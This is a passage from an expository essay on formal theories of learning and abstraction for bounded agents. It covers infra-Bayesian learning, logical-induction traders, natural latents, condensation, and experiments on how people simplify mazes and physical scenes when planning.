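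In the second, the agent goes through repeated episodes of fixed length in a world with finitely many states, and an opponent may choose among the permitted results of each action. If the rewards in an episode are suitably limited, the bound on total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Playing 100 times as many episodes therefore cuts the bound on average regret by a factor of about ten, compared with 4.6 for the best earlier bound. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the best guarantee rather than with the best policy in hindsight. For some problems of this kind, the time needed to match the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

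They estimate what will happen next with a market much like the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside what the hypothesis allows. The bettors' total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning forever. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. The error is the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. A Bayesian with a grain of truth has a similar bound.

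One extra bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward. An incomplete hypothesis can't always correct such overestimates. If it guarantees only that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, an estimate of 0.9 is compatible with it, even if the action keeps earning 0.8.

These results concern how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their algorithm for the episodic problem isn't efficient and leave open whether any efficient algorithm can do as well. An agent with limited computation can't use their algorithm on a problem of realistic size.

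### Is the agent too pessimistic?

An agent that always prepares for the worst seems likely to miss good opportunities. The gambler with the incomplete law, for instance, would keep guessing 1 after only a third of the 0s, even after seeing that a 1 follows half of all 0s.

Appel and Kosoy answer that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that the agent must have low regret against all the true ones. Suppose the gambler also considers the hypothesis that the probability of a 1 after a 0 is always at least 1/2. Someone who knew this could earn at least 1 point on average after a 0 by always guessing 1. Low regret against this hypothesis requires the gambler's average after a 0 to approach at least 1 point, so the gambler can't keep earning only 2/3. In general, the agent must eventually do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows.

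This is a good answer when the agent has a hypothesis for the pattern it should exploit. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has no such hypothesis. It chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out with a probability between 30% and 70% and another with a probability between 40% and 80%. Both probabilities may change before every play. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payout, even if the first keeps paying out more often. The researchers defend this choice as correct because an opponent might be making the first machine look attractive to lower its payout probability later.

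They built the first working infra-Bayesian learner and compared it with two kinds of Bayesian learner on a pair of slot machines that paid out 70% and 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the player occasionally lost 1,000 points on the better machine. One kind of Bayesian always took the action with the highest expected reward, and the other chose partly at random to explore. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 points. Bayesians that started with the correct 99% had median regrets of 9.6 for the first kind and 28.8 for the second, but both kinds had a median regret of about 600 if they started by giving risky worlds a 1% chance. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 for the two kinds of Bayesian with the correct prior.

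The experiment therefore shows both a benefit and a drawback of caution. But it doesn't test what an agent does when the truth is missing from its hypotheses, since every agent considered both kinds of world. The Bayesian agent with the right prior and no random exploration never had a higher median regret than the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

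How pessimistic the agent is also depends on which uncertainties get a probability. Suppose someone planning the week thinks a meteor might destroy the city tomorrow. If they give the meteor a 1% chance, it lowers the value of every long-term project by the same proportion and hardly affects which one they choose. If they refuse to give it a probability, the worst case is always the meteor, and the best plan is whatever is still worth doing in that case, such as phoning their parents. Infra-Bayesianism allows both treatments, but the person using it has to decide which uncertainties get a probability.

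### Scientific theories as traders

Ngo had wanted to replace probabilities for propositions with degrees of truth for models, and had criticised logical induction for assigning such probabilities. In 2026 he proposed that logical induction goes a long way towards a formal theory of science, having come to think that he had overlooked its traders. Like scientific theories, traders can specialise in a few predictions and leave the rest to others. They aren't mutually exclusive, and at any time most of them aren't yet under consideration. A trader's wealth might serve as something like its degree of truth.

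Ngo lists four ways in which the comparison falls short:

- **Old evidence.** Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and when Einstein's theory explained the orbit, they counted this in its favour. A new trader earns nothing for explaining the past. Letting it bet on old questions would change the old prices, so the whole market might have to run again.
- **Traders without models.** A trader can make money by spotting inconsistent prices, with no model of the world at all. Ngo expects the largest profits to go to traders with real insights, but nobody has proved this.
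- **Improving a theory.** Scientists can correct one mistake in a theory and keep most of the credit for its past successes. The market only adds programs from a list. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to new traders or invest in each other.
- **Wealth and truth.** If a mostly true theory divides its wealth among a hundred slightly different versions, each is still mostly true but has a hundredth of the money. A trader also earns most by disagreeing with the market, so a contrarian could become richer than a rival that is right more often.

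On the last point, Ngo suggests that a model's degree of truth could instead determine how much to trust it over habit or intuition. This avoids making models compete for a fixed amount of money, but the suggestion doesn't include a way to calculate the degree of truth.

One reader objects that the traders' starting budgets are arbitrary. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, each trader on the list gets half the weight of the one before, so the thirtieth gets about a billionth of the total. A different list could put the same trader first. Both markets would meet the criterion, because a trader that can make unlimited profits can still do so with a billionth of the stake. A trader's success does affect how much it can afford to lose, but its wealth also depends heavily on its position in the list, which has nothing to do with truth. The algorithm must also keep running every trader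 it has added, including those that have lost everything. The reader prefers a related design in which hypotheses bid for control of decisions and stop using computation when they run out of money.

Another reply defends the older ideal by starting with Solomonoff induction and adding one human limitation, that people are very bad at measuring how complicated a theory is. Suppose a theorist adds a 10-bit table to a theory so that it reproduces ten past coin tosses. The table makes the data 2¹⁰ times as probable but the theory 2¹⁰ times less probable in advance, so a Solomonoff predictor doesn't favor the theory with the table over the one without it. A scientist who can judge the length of a theory only to within 50 bits can't tell whether it contains such a table. But if the theory correctly predicts the next ten tosses, the scientist doesn't need to measure its length, because nobody could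 have copied in results that didn't exist yet.

This explains why scientists value advance predictions more than explanations of old data, and why old data still count. Logical induction does worse here because it gives new traders no credit for old data. But the reply also assumes that the true hypothesis happens to consist of separate parts that cover different subjects. Its explanation of why partial theories succeed depends mostly on that assumption, and a theory of abstraction would have to explain why the assumption holds.

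### Where partial hypotheses come from

Both theories improve on the ideal Bayesian agent in how they use a partial hypothesis, but they offer much less guidance on how to find one. Infra-Bayesianism takes the set of hypotheses as given. Logical induction generates traders by working through a list of all efficient programs, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it "invents" theories only by "sheer brute force".

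Incomplete hypotheses make the search easier in one respect. If a world has twenty independent yes-or-no features, there are about a million complete descriptions but only forty claims about a single feature, and a learner can test each claim separately. Once it has settled five features, it can use them before settling the rest. But this only helps if the learner knows which twenty features to test.

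The number of possible partial laws is enormous, even for strings of 0s and 1s. The four possible pairs of symbols give 16 laws about which pairs never occur, so a learner could soon find "a 1 is never followed by a 1" by trying them all. For blocks of six symbols there are 2⁶⁴ such laws, or about 18 billion billion. Ngo's idea of traders that invest in one another is a more promising start than trying every law, because new hypotheses could reuse concepts that have already proved useful. So far it is only a suggestion, with no algorithm and no theorem about which concepts such a market would come to contain.

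## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

When a learner builds new hypotheses out of concepts that have already proved useful, what it learns next depends on its history, so two such learners in the same world could end up with very different concepts. A general theory of abstraction needs some limit on how much they can differ. One theory can cover people, animals and machines if the world determines which summaries are good, but each kind of learner may need its own theory if this depends on the learner's senses, memory and goals.

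Philosophers have an older version of the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who call some properties more "natural" than others usually mean that the difference is objective, and would remain even if human interests had been very different or intelligent life had never existed. Many philosophers find the notion too unclear to be useful. Recent proposals try to replace it with conditions on probabilities.

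### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth, who defended latent variables against Ngo's criticism of Bayesian reasoning, put forward the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Under this hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the objects and concepts people normally use. The hypothesis also predicts that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries. If it is true, AI systems will share many human concepts, which would make the systems much easier to understand.

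Wentworth's favourite example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Suppose the factor is 100 and an observer starts with velocities accurate to one part in 10²⁰. After ten collisions, the errors are as large as the velocities themselves. A molecule of air collides ten times in about 1.5 billionths of a second. After that, only the quantities that collisions can't change are still useful for prediction. These are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Wentworth argues that this is true for any observer, including a superintelligence.

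A slightly better observer gains nothing, because there is no useful quantity to discover beyond these three numbers, short of a perfect simulation. An ideal Bayesian agent with slightly inaccurate measurements would therefore rely on the three numbers too. In this case, limited data make the abstraction necessary even with unlimited computation.

A gas at equilibrium is an unusually favourable case for the hypothesis, which is interesting only if concepts such as "tree" and "window" work in a similar way.

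### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a precise version of such a concept. Divide a system into parts *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The parts are independent of one another given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to work out Λ.

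For two parts, the conditions are

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon,\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *H*(Λ|*X*₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once *X*₁ is known, and ε is a small tolerance. A weaker version of redundancy requires only that Λ can be worked out when any one part is missing. With two parts, the two versions are the same.

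For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it many times. One coin lands heads 1/3 of the time and the other 2/3. Let Λ be which coin it is, which takes 1 bit to record. The tosses are independent given the coin, so mediation holds exactly. But a single toss leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the coin, while a batch of ten leaves 0.457 and a batch of a hundred leaves only 0.0012. The identity of the coin is therefore a very good natural latent over two batches of a hundred tosses, but a poor one over two single tosses.

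The fit is worse if the coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1. No batch reveals the exact bias. A batch of 1,000 tosses usually reveals it to the nearest tenth, but two batches from the same coin agree more closely than the rounded bias can explain, so mediation fails. Longer batches make the rounded bias easier to recover, but they also make the unexplained agreement more precise.

Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser definition, which allows a latent to remain partly random but gives a less satisfying guarantee. They thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, so the question is open.

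Some systems have no natural latent. In the golden mean process, the past and future are independent given the last symbol, but the last symbol can't always be determined from the future. If the next symbol is 1, the last must have been 0, but if the next is 0, the last is equally likely to have been either. On average, knowing the future reduces the uncertainty about the last symbol only from 0.918 bits to 0.667. The best summary for predicting a process is therefore not always a natural latent.

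### When one agent can translate another's concepts

W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make identical predictions with completely different inner workings. Wentworth and Lorell ask when it is still possible to translate between such models. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in two parts of the world, and each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers, whichever latent Bob has chosen.

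Alice has this guarantee if her latent is natural. When Bob's latent is fixed at some value, the two parts are independent. But Alice's latent can be worked out from either part, and both always give the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then

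$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2$$

With the two coins and batches of a hundred, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.0025 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, with two batches of 1,000 tosses and a bias that can be anything from 0 to 1. They ask whether the first batch had more heads or tails. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Knowing the exact bias therefore leaves at most 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping observations into a few large batches.

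Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of either batch as his latent, because the two batches are independent once one of them is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each batch alone. With batches of a hundred flips, Bob's record contains about 93 bits and Alice's latent only one. He can work out from his record which coin was flipped, but she can't reconstruct his record from her latent. Translation is guaranteed in both directions only if both latents are natural.

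A natural latent also contains the least information of any latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems with limited room for information to use natural latents often. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and haven't proved it.

The theorem assumes two Bayesians who already agree on their predictions, so it isn't a theory of bounded agents, which often disagree when they have different memories or computing budgets. It also doesn't limit how much computation it can take to translate one agent's latent into the other's. Bob's latent might determine Alice's only through a code that would take longer than the age of the universe to break.

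In *The Plan*, Wentworth adds that natural latents help identify what information a high-level description should contain. They help much less with deciding how to represent that information or working out what laws connect the variables.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with a whole system of concepts at once. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched, ignoring storage and the clerk's thinking.

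Sharing notebooks between subjects avoids repeating text. For example, a notebook on differential equations could have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject's notebook had its own copy of the material, a clerk who needed both notebooks would fetch the same material twice.

Ordinary compression makes the whole collection as short as possible, but you usually have to unpack all of it to answer any question. Condensation sorts the collection so that answering a typical question takes only a small part of it. Demski calls this "local relevance" in *Condensation and Relevance*.

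Suppose four weather stations, two in the north and two in the south, each report three yes-or-no facts: whether it is the rainy season, which is the same everywhere; whether there is a storm in the station's region; and whether the station's rain gauge has jammed. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the seven different facts as independent and equally likely to be true or false. In the condensed scheme, each fact has its own one-bit notebook.

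| Stations the visitor asks about | Condensed notebooks (bits) | One compressed file (bits) | One file per station (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Both northern stations | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| One northern, one southern | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All four | 7 | 7 | 12 |

Eisenstat's main cost measure takes into account that a clerk who fetches a notebook about one region's storms will always have the notebook about the season too. Call notebook *M* "above" notebook *N* if it has all of *N*'s tags and at least one more. For a set of questions *A*, the cost is

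$$\text{cost}(A)=\sum_{N\ \text{needed for}\ A}H(N\mid\text{notebooks above }N)\;\ge\;H(\text{answers to }A)$$

No scheme can use less information than the answers contain. A scheme is a perfect condensation if it reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions, as the condensed notebooks in the example do.

Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same answers correspond to each other. Their individual notebooks can differ, but the information in each notebook together with all those above it must match. For instance, another librarian might write in the northern storm notebook only whether the answer about the storm matches the answer about the season. That notebook is useless alone, but a clerk who needs it always has the season notebook as well. Two nearly perfect condensations correspond approximately.

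Natural latents describe the same example less completely. No natural latent exists for all four stations, because the season is the only fact that every station reports, and the two northern stations still have their storm in common once the season is known. The season and the northern storm together form a natural latent for the northern pair, while the season alone is a natural latent for one northern and one southern station. Condensation fits these overlapping concepts into one hierarchy. It also includes the jammed gauges, which natural latents leave out because only one station reports each of them.

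Perfect condensation strictly requires that every notebook's contents be recoverable from any single answer it helps to give. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes this requirement. For example, suppose there is a collection of biased dice, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. Recovering a die's bias then takes many sums involving that die, not just one. If the latents affect clearly different sets of observations, as they can in this example, two good schemes should still match one to one.

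Otherwise the match is looser. Suppose two people summarise a random walk by recording its rough position at certain times, which they choose by repeatedly dividing the period into smaller intervals. If they divide it at different points, their summaries may have no times in common, but a few entries in one summary still nearly determine each entry in the other. Eisenstat leaves open whether a closer match is possible here and whether the same result holds for other systems, and says the theory needs examples that are less artificial.

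In other cases, no good scheme exists. Two fair coin tosses give answers to three questions: whether the first landed heads, whether the second did, and whether they match. Any two of these answers are independent, so they share no information that a notebook could hold. Three separate notebooks use 3 bits, although the three answers together contain only 2 bits of information because any two determine the third. There is no natural latent here either. A commenter on an earlier essay also called *Natural Latents* asks how the theory could handle information like this, which exists only in combinations of parts. That is a fair question about living things, for example, where much depends on how the parts work together.

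Condensation is closer than natural latents to a theory of bounded agents because it penalizes retrieving information. But Demski points out that it doesn't account for the computation required, and that its rules about visitors and tags are somewhat artificial. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the most efficient scheme would be to store a separate compressed answer to each question, with no shared concepts. He suggests that penalizing storage as well might restore shared concepts.

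Purpose also enters the theory through the list of questions. If nobody ever asked about the southern stations, the southern storm notebook would disappear, even though the weather would be the same. Demski reports that Eisenstat is more doubtful than Wentworth that there is one correct way to represent the world. But once the questions are fixed, Eisenstat's mathematics can still single out a correct set of concepts.

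### Doubts about real concepts

Both theories depend on how a learner first divides the world into variables. Suppose the lengths and widths of some rectangles vary independently. A learner who records length and width finds no correlation between them, while one who records the perimeter and area of the same rectangles finds a strong correlation and might invent a latent variable called "size" to explain it.

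Wentworth replies that physics supplies a preferred division because things mostly affect what is near them. A variable that mixed the states of five distant places would be strange. Critics answer that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes particles that may be far apart. Locality rules out many odd descriptions, but nobody has shown that the rest all lead to the same natural latents.

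Another complaint was that Wentworth's earlier theorems applied only to infinitely many variables. A reviewer who shared his aims objected that real categories, such as windows, have only finitely many members. The theorems couldn't be treated as approximations, because in some cases the infinite result wasn't the limit of the finite ones. Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated the difficulty of extending them. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, formally proved several of his results but criticised the project's progress.

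The 2025 theorem answers the objection about infinity, since it works for two parts and includes explicit error bounds. The same reviewer also doubted that the mathematics has much to do with windows, and the theorem doesn't answer that. To show that "window" is a natural latent, someone would have to identify the parts, estimate the probabilities and check both conditions.

The definition also looks circular. If the concept of a window is whatever other windows reveal about one window, we must already know which things are windows. According to a reply in the discussion of the earlier essay, the two halves of the definition work like simultaneous equations. A group's typical features depend on its members, and its membership depends on those features, but usually only a few combinations of members and features are consistent. This seems right for well-separated groups. According to the same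 reply, choosing which features to measure is still a separate problem.

### Concepts that depend on the observer

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds share concepts, they do so almost entirely because the minds are similar. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". An agent with unlimited memory can store a list of what to do in every situation, so it doesn't need concepts.

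To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood imagines a board of 36 black and white squares. An agent moves a cursor around the board and can change the colour of the square it is on. One agent gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Another gets a point for each white square on the outer edge and each black square in the middle block of 16. Both have too little memory for a complete list of the squares. Harwood expects the first to learn "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to learn "edge" and "middle". Knowing which half a square is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is in the middle, because each half has 8 of its 18 squares in the middle block.

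Harwood concludes that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires learners to be similar in so many ways, including their senses, surroundings, limits and goals, that it comes close to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth accepts only some of these conditions. He agrees the agents must live in mostly the same environment, but he thinks very capable agents can overcome differences in their senses, as people did when they learned to use infrared light and radio waves. He says it would count against the hypothesis if agents with different goals and limits failed to converge, as long as their goals required general abilities and they had acquired them. Less capable agents would use only some of the natural abstractions. Other descriptions remain possible, but in his view they need vastly more computation or data.

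The board game isn't a clear counterexample to this position, because if the colours start out random, no square carries information about any other and the board has no natural latents. But the example shows that useful abstractions don't have to be natural. The scoring rule alone makes "top half" worth knowing, and a theory of natural latents can't explain why an agent learned it. Another commenter notes that if both agents played on one board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. An agent's goals can therefore become part of the world that other agents need to model.

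Wentworth's requirement of general ability also weakens the hypothesis as an account of ordinary bounded agents. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at long and varied goals must have accurate information about its environment, so we would expect such agents to have much in common. Agents with narrow goals could share very little and still fit the hypothesis, since each might use a different part of the same set of concepts. Wentworth's one prediction about them is that their concepts should come from a set of distinct options instead of shading into one another. Harwood's essay mentions Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes in goals might produce only small changes in concepts. Measuring this would make the disagreement much easier to settle, but Harwood knew of no work that had done so.

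Even for the gas, the best summary depends to some extent on how precisely the observer can measure. The energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box are the best summary only because no observer's measurements are precise enough to predict individual collisions. With precise enough instruments, the positions and velocities of nearby molecules would also matter over a short enough time. Without such instruments, the observer's goal makes no difference to which quantities are useful. Even someone who cares only about where one molecule will be a second from now can't do better than to use the same three.

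Commenters on *The Plan* raise two more doubts. One is that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind wouldn't find them natural. The other is about Wentworth's observation that diagrams with a few boxes and arrows work well in many fields. A commenter suggests that they seem universal because people don't try to draw the alternatives. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and a computer simulation can reproduce that temperature, but no simple diagram explains why it isn't −96°C. People may therefore overestimate how well the world abstracts, because they mostly study questions where abstraction works.

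### Shared world or shared data

Wentworth and Lorell cite children's ability to learn a word from a handful of examples as evidence that minds converge on the same concepts. A word could refer to any of 2¹⁰⁰ groupings of a hundred objects, and three labelled examples would still leave 2⁹⁷. The child must therefore have had a short list of likely groupings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but children also have similar brains, senses and needs, and the list could have come from any of these.

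Wentworth and Lorell also point out that separately trained neural networks often represent things in similar ways. Sceptics argued in 2026 that this has a more ordinary explanation than the structure of reality. People photograph things they find interesting, with cameras built around human vision, and write about the same things, so networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text both learn from what people have selected and described. Most networks also share a bias toward simple solutions.

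One answer is that the remaining differences would disappear if networks learned from everything at once, including telescope images, medical scans and protein structures. The sceptics reply that human instruments and theories shape these data too. They also doubt that descriptions at different scales fit together into one. For example, physicists can describe a lens very well using light rays, but near the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup, the ray description fails and they need different concepts. A network that had learned only about rays couldn't reach those concepts by gradually refining its own.

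This argument weakens the evidence that very different learners would agree on their predictions about the same variables. It does not affect the theorems about natural latents, because they apply only where two agents already agree in this way. Networks trained on human data may continue to share human concepts, but that could change if the data changes.

A better test would keep the world the same and change how the learners observe it. For example, researchers could train one network on radar recordings of a busy street and another on sound recordings of the same street, without any human labels or text. If both networks developed a concept that translated into "lorry", it couldn't have come from human descriptions. The researchers could then give the networks different tasks and see whether both still had the concept.

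## Experiments on how people simplify the world

Psychologists can run a similar test on people by showing them a scene, giving them a goal, and finding out which parts of the scene they noticed or remember. If people leave out most of the scene, a theory of intelligence has to explain which parts they keep and how they choose them.

### Resource-rational analysis

Many Bayesian models of the mind follow "rational analysis", a method that the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990. A researcher specifies a person's goals and environment, assumes as few mental limits as possible, and works out the best behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that the limits matter too much to leave out. Their method applies Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to the brain. Among all the mental procedures *h* that a brain *B* can carry out, the best is

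$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal H_B}\;\mathbb E[\text{value of the result}]-\mathbb E[\text{cost of time and effort}]$$

Suppose someone bets repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. An ideal Bayesian who had seen enough tosses would always bet on heads. But this bettor can't access the probability directly and can only imagine tosses, 70% of which come up heads. A correct bet earns 1 point, and each imagined toss takes effort worth 0.03 points. After subtracting effort, a blind guess earns 0.50 points on average, following one imagined toss earns 0.55, and following the majority of three earns 0.52. One imagined toss is therefore best, and the bettor chooses heads 70% of the time. If a correct bet earned 10 points, imagining about a dozen tosses would be best.

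People often choose each option roughly in proportion to how often it pays off. Lieder and Griffiths report that people move towards always choosing the better option as the stakes rise, as this account predicts.

Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already given people good procedures for most decisions. They don't claim that people solve the formula in their heads, and they say it is too early to know how close people come to the optimum. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between making good decisions and saving time, but they made the same choice as the best strategy in only about 55% of cases.

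The method's last step is to revise the assumed problem or limits when predictions fail. A determined researcher could probably find limits that make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the most convincing tests set them in advance.

### Seven obstacles in a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues ran such a test in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) and registered their predictions beforehand. Participants used arrow keys to move a dot to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze.

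Ho and colleagues assume that people plan with a "construal", a version of the maze that includes only some of the obstacles. Its value is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here *c* is the set of obstacles included, |*c*| is how many there are, and π_*c* is the best plan for a maze that contains only those. *U* measures how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step subtracts 1 point. Suppose the best route takes 14 steps and depends on only two of the obstacles. Representing those two gives a value of −14 − 2 = −16, while representing all seven gives −21. Someone who leaves out one of the two may plan a route straight through it and get stuck, which scores far lower than either representation.

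The model is more likely to select better construals. If one construal is worth a point less than another, the model is about 22,000 times less likely to select it. To predict how aware people will be of a particular obstacle, the model adds up the probabilities of all the construals that include it.

After each maze, participants rated their awareness of every obstacle on an eight-point scale, which Ho and colleagues rescaled to 0–1. Some participants instead saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to choose the right one. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them. The last column of the table gives the change in each measure when the model's prediction rises by one standard deviation.

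| Version of the task | People | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze visible throughout | 161 | Awareness | +0.133 |
| Obstacles vanish at the first move | 162 | Awareness | +0.115 |
| Mazes with relevant obstacles far from the route | 78 | Awareness | +0.175 |
| The same mazes | 78 | Correct recall | Odds × 1.9 |
| Obstacles hidden, first set of mazes | 167 | Whether the person looked | Odds × 2.0 |
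| Obstacles hidden, mazes with distant relevant obstacles | 179 | Whether the person looked | Odds × 2.2 |

People might remember some obstacles better only because they are easier to see, or because the dot passed close to them. Ho and colleagues therefore showed one new group the same patterns for the same length of time, but asked them to watch for a red dot. Another group followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route an earlier participant had taken, so they made the same moves without planning. After allowing for what both groups remembered, a rise of one standard deviation in the model's prediction still multiplied the odds of correct recall by about 1.8. The effect on awareness ratings was much smaller than before, at 0.054.

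The red-dot group comes close to testing whether purpose affects what people represent, because its members saw the same picture but had a different task. What people remembered after planning depended partly on what they needed for the plan.

Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors. Two came from programs that search through possible moves on the complete map, and two from measures of which squares someone is likely to pass through. The rest were simple measures such as distance from the start, the goal or the route. In the mazes with distant relevant obstacles and in the computer-mouse experiments, removing the construal model from the combined analysis worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor. In the first two experiments, removing distance from the route worsened the fit most, and removing the construal model had the second-largest effect.

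### The cost of finding the best simplification

A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible construals. To make their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer find the best plan for each one and test that plan in the full maze. A person who did this would save no effort, since solving the maze once with all seven obstacles would take much less work. With thirty obstacles, there would be more than a billion construals. Ho and colleagues state that their calculation predicts what people represent and doesn't describe how they arrive at it.

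Past learning could supply a rough idea of which objects tend to matter, as Lieder and Griffiths suggest for decisions in general. But Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that such shortcuts don't easily carry over to new tasks. They propose that people build the simplified model while they plan, in a loop of three steps:

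- **Simulate.** Imagine the next move on the current map, which at first contains only the start, the goal and the cross.
- **Look ahead.** Check the real maze to see whether anything is in the way.
- **Encode.** Add any obstacle found to the map and plan a new route from there. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while may drop out of memory.

If the imagined route runs into three obstacles, the planner makes four plans, on maps with zero, one, two and three of those obstacles. It never plans on the full map or compares construals. It can do this because the maze is still on the screen, so it can look there for whatever the mental map lacks.

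The loop doesn't guarantee the shortest route. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on 40 random mazes, scoring each on the length of its route, with penalties for computation and for memory, measured by the number of objects represented. The just-in-time method did best under most combinations of penalties, and on average represented fewer objects than Ho's model. Ho's model did best only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for memory. When the penalty for computation was large and the one for memory small, representing everything did best, presumably because it avoids replanning. A complete model can therefore be the best choice even for a planner with limited resources.

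### Predicting where a ball will land

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho's data and ran their own experiments on physical prediction. Participants saw a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted where it would land. On some trials they then saw one bumper in two slightly different positions and had to say which position was right. In this task, the model simulates the ball falling with some random error, and adds a bumper when the ball comes near it. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlate with people's behaviour.

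| Task | People | Just-in-time model | Ho's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of obstacles in mazes | 78 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Looking at hidden obstacles, first set of mazes | 167 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Looking at hidden obstacles, second set | 179 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall of bumpers | 220 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall of bumpers in scenes where the models disagree | 50 | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The results with hidden obstacles are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody can choose the best set of obstacles before finding out where they are. This version of the task therefore favours any model that discovers obstacles along the way. In the two ordinary recall tasks, the models' predictions were so similar that both fitted well.

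The last experiment was designed to distinguish Ho's model from the just-in-time model. The ball was certain to hit some bumpers, but would almost certainly have landed in the same one of five buckets without them. It hit other bumpers only about half the time, but hitting them changed which bucket it landed in. Ho's model predicts that people will remember the second kind and ignore the first. People tended to do the opposite, as the just-in-time model predicts. Chen and colleagues had set the just-in-time model's parameters in the previous experiment and didn't adjust them for this one.

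Two further experiments, with 100 people each, tested whether people simply remember what they look at. In one, the colour of some bumpers showed that they were only background and that the ball would pass through them. People remembered these less well than solid bumpers in the same positions. In the other, swapping a teleporter's entrance and exit changed the ball's path while leaving the picture almost the same. People answered correctly for 69% of the bumpers that the ball hit, but did no better than chance on the ones it missed.

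These results complicate the idea that people keep only what serves their purpose. People's goals determine what they simulate, but they remember the objects they encounter in the simulation, even those that don't affect the answer. Working out which objects don't matter would take extra simulations, so a limited agent may do better to keep a few useless details.

### Nearby objects, scale and shape

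People also attend to details that the task doesn't need. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from Ho's mazes and found that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its closest neighbours too, even after allowing for how relevant each obstacle was. The effect appeared again in a new experiment that tracked participants' eyes while they were supposed to look at the centre. Its strength varied a good deal from person to person. People came closer to the best construal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze.

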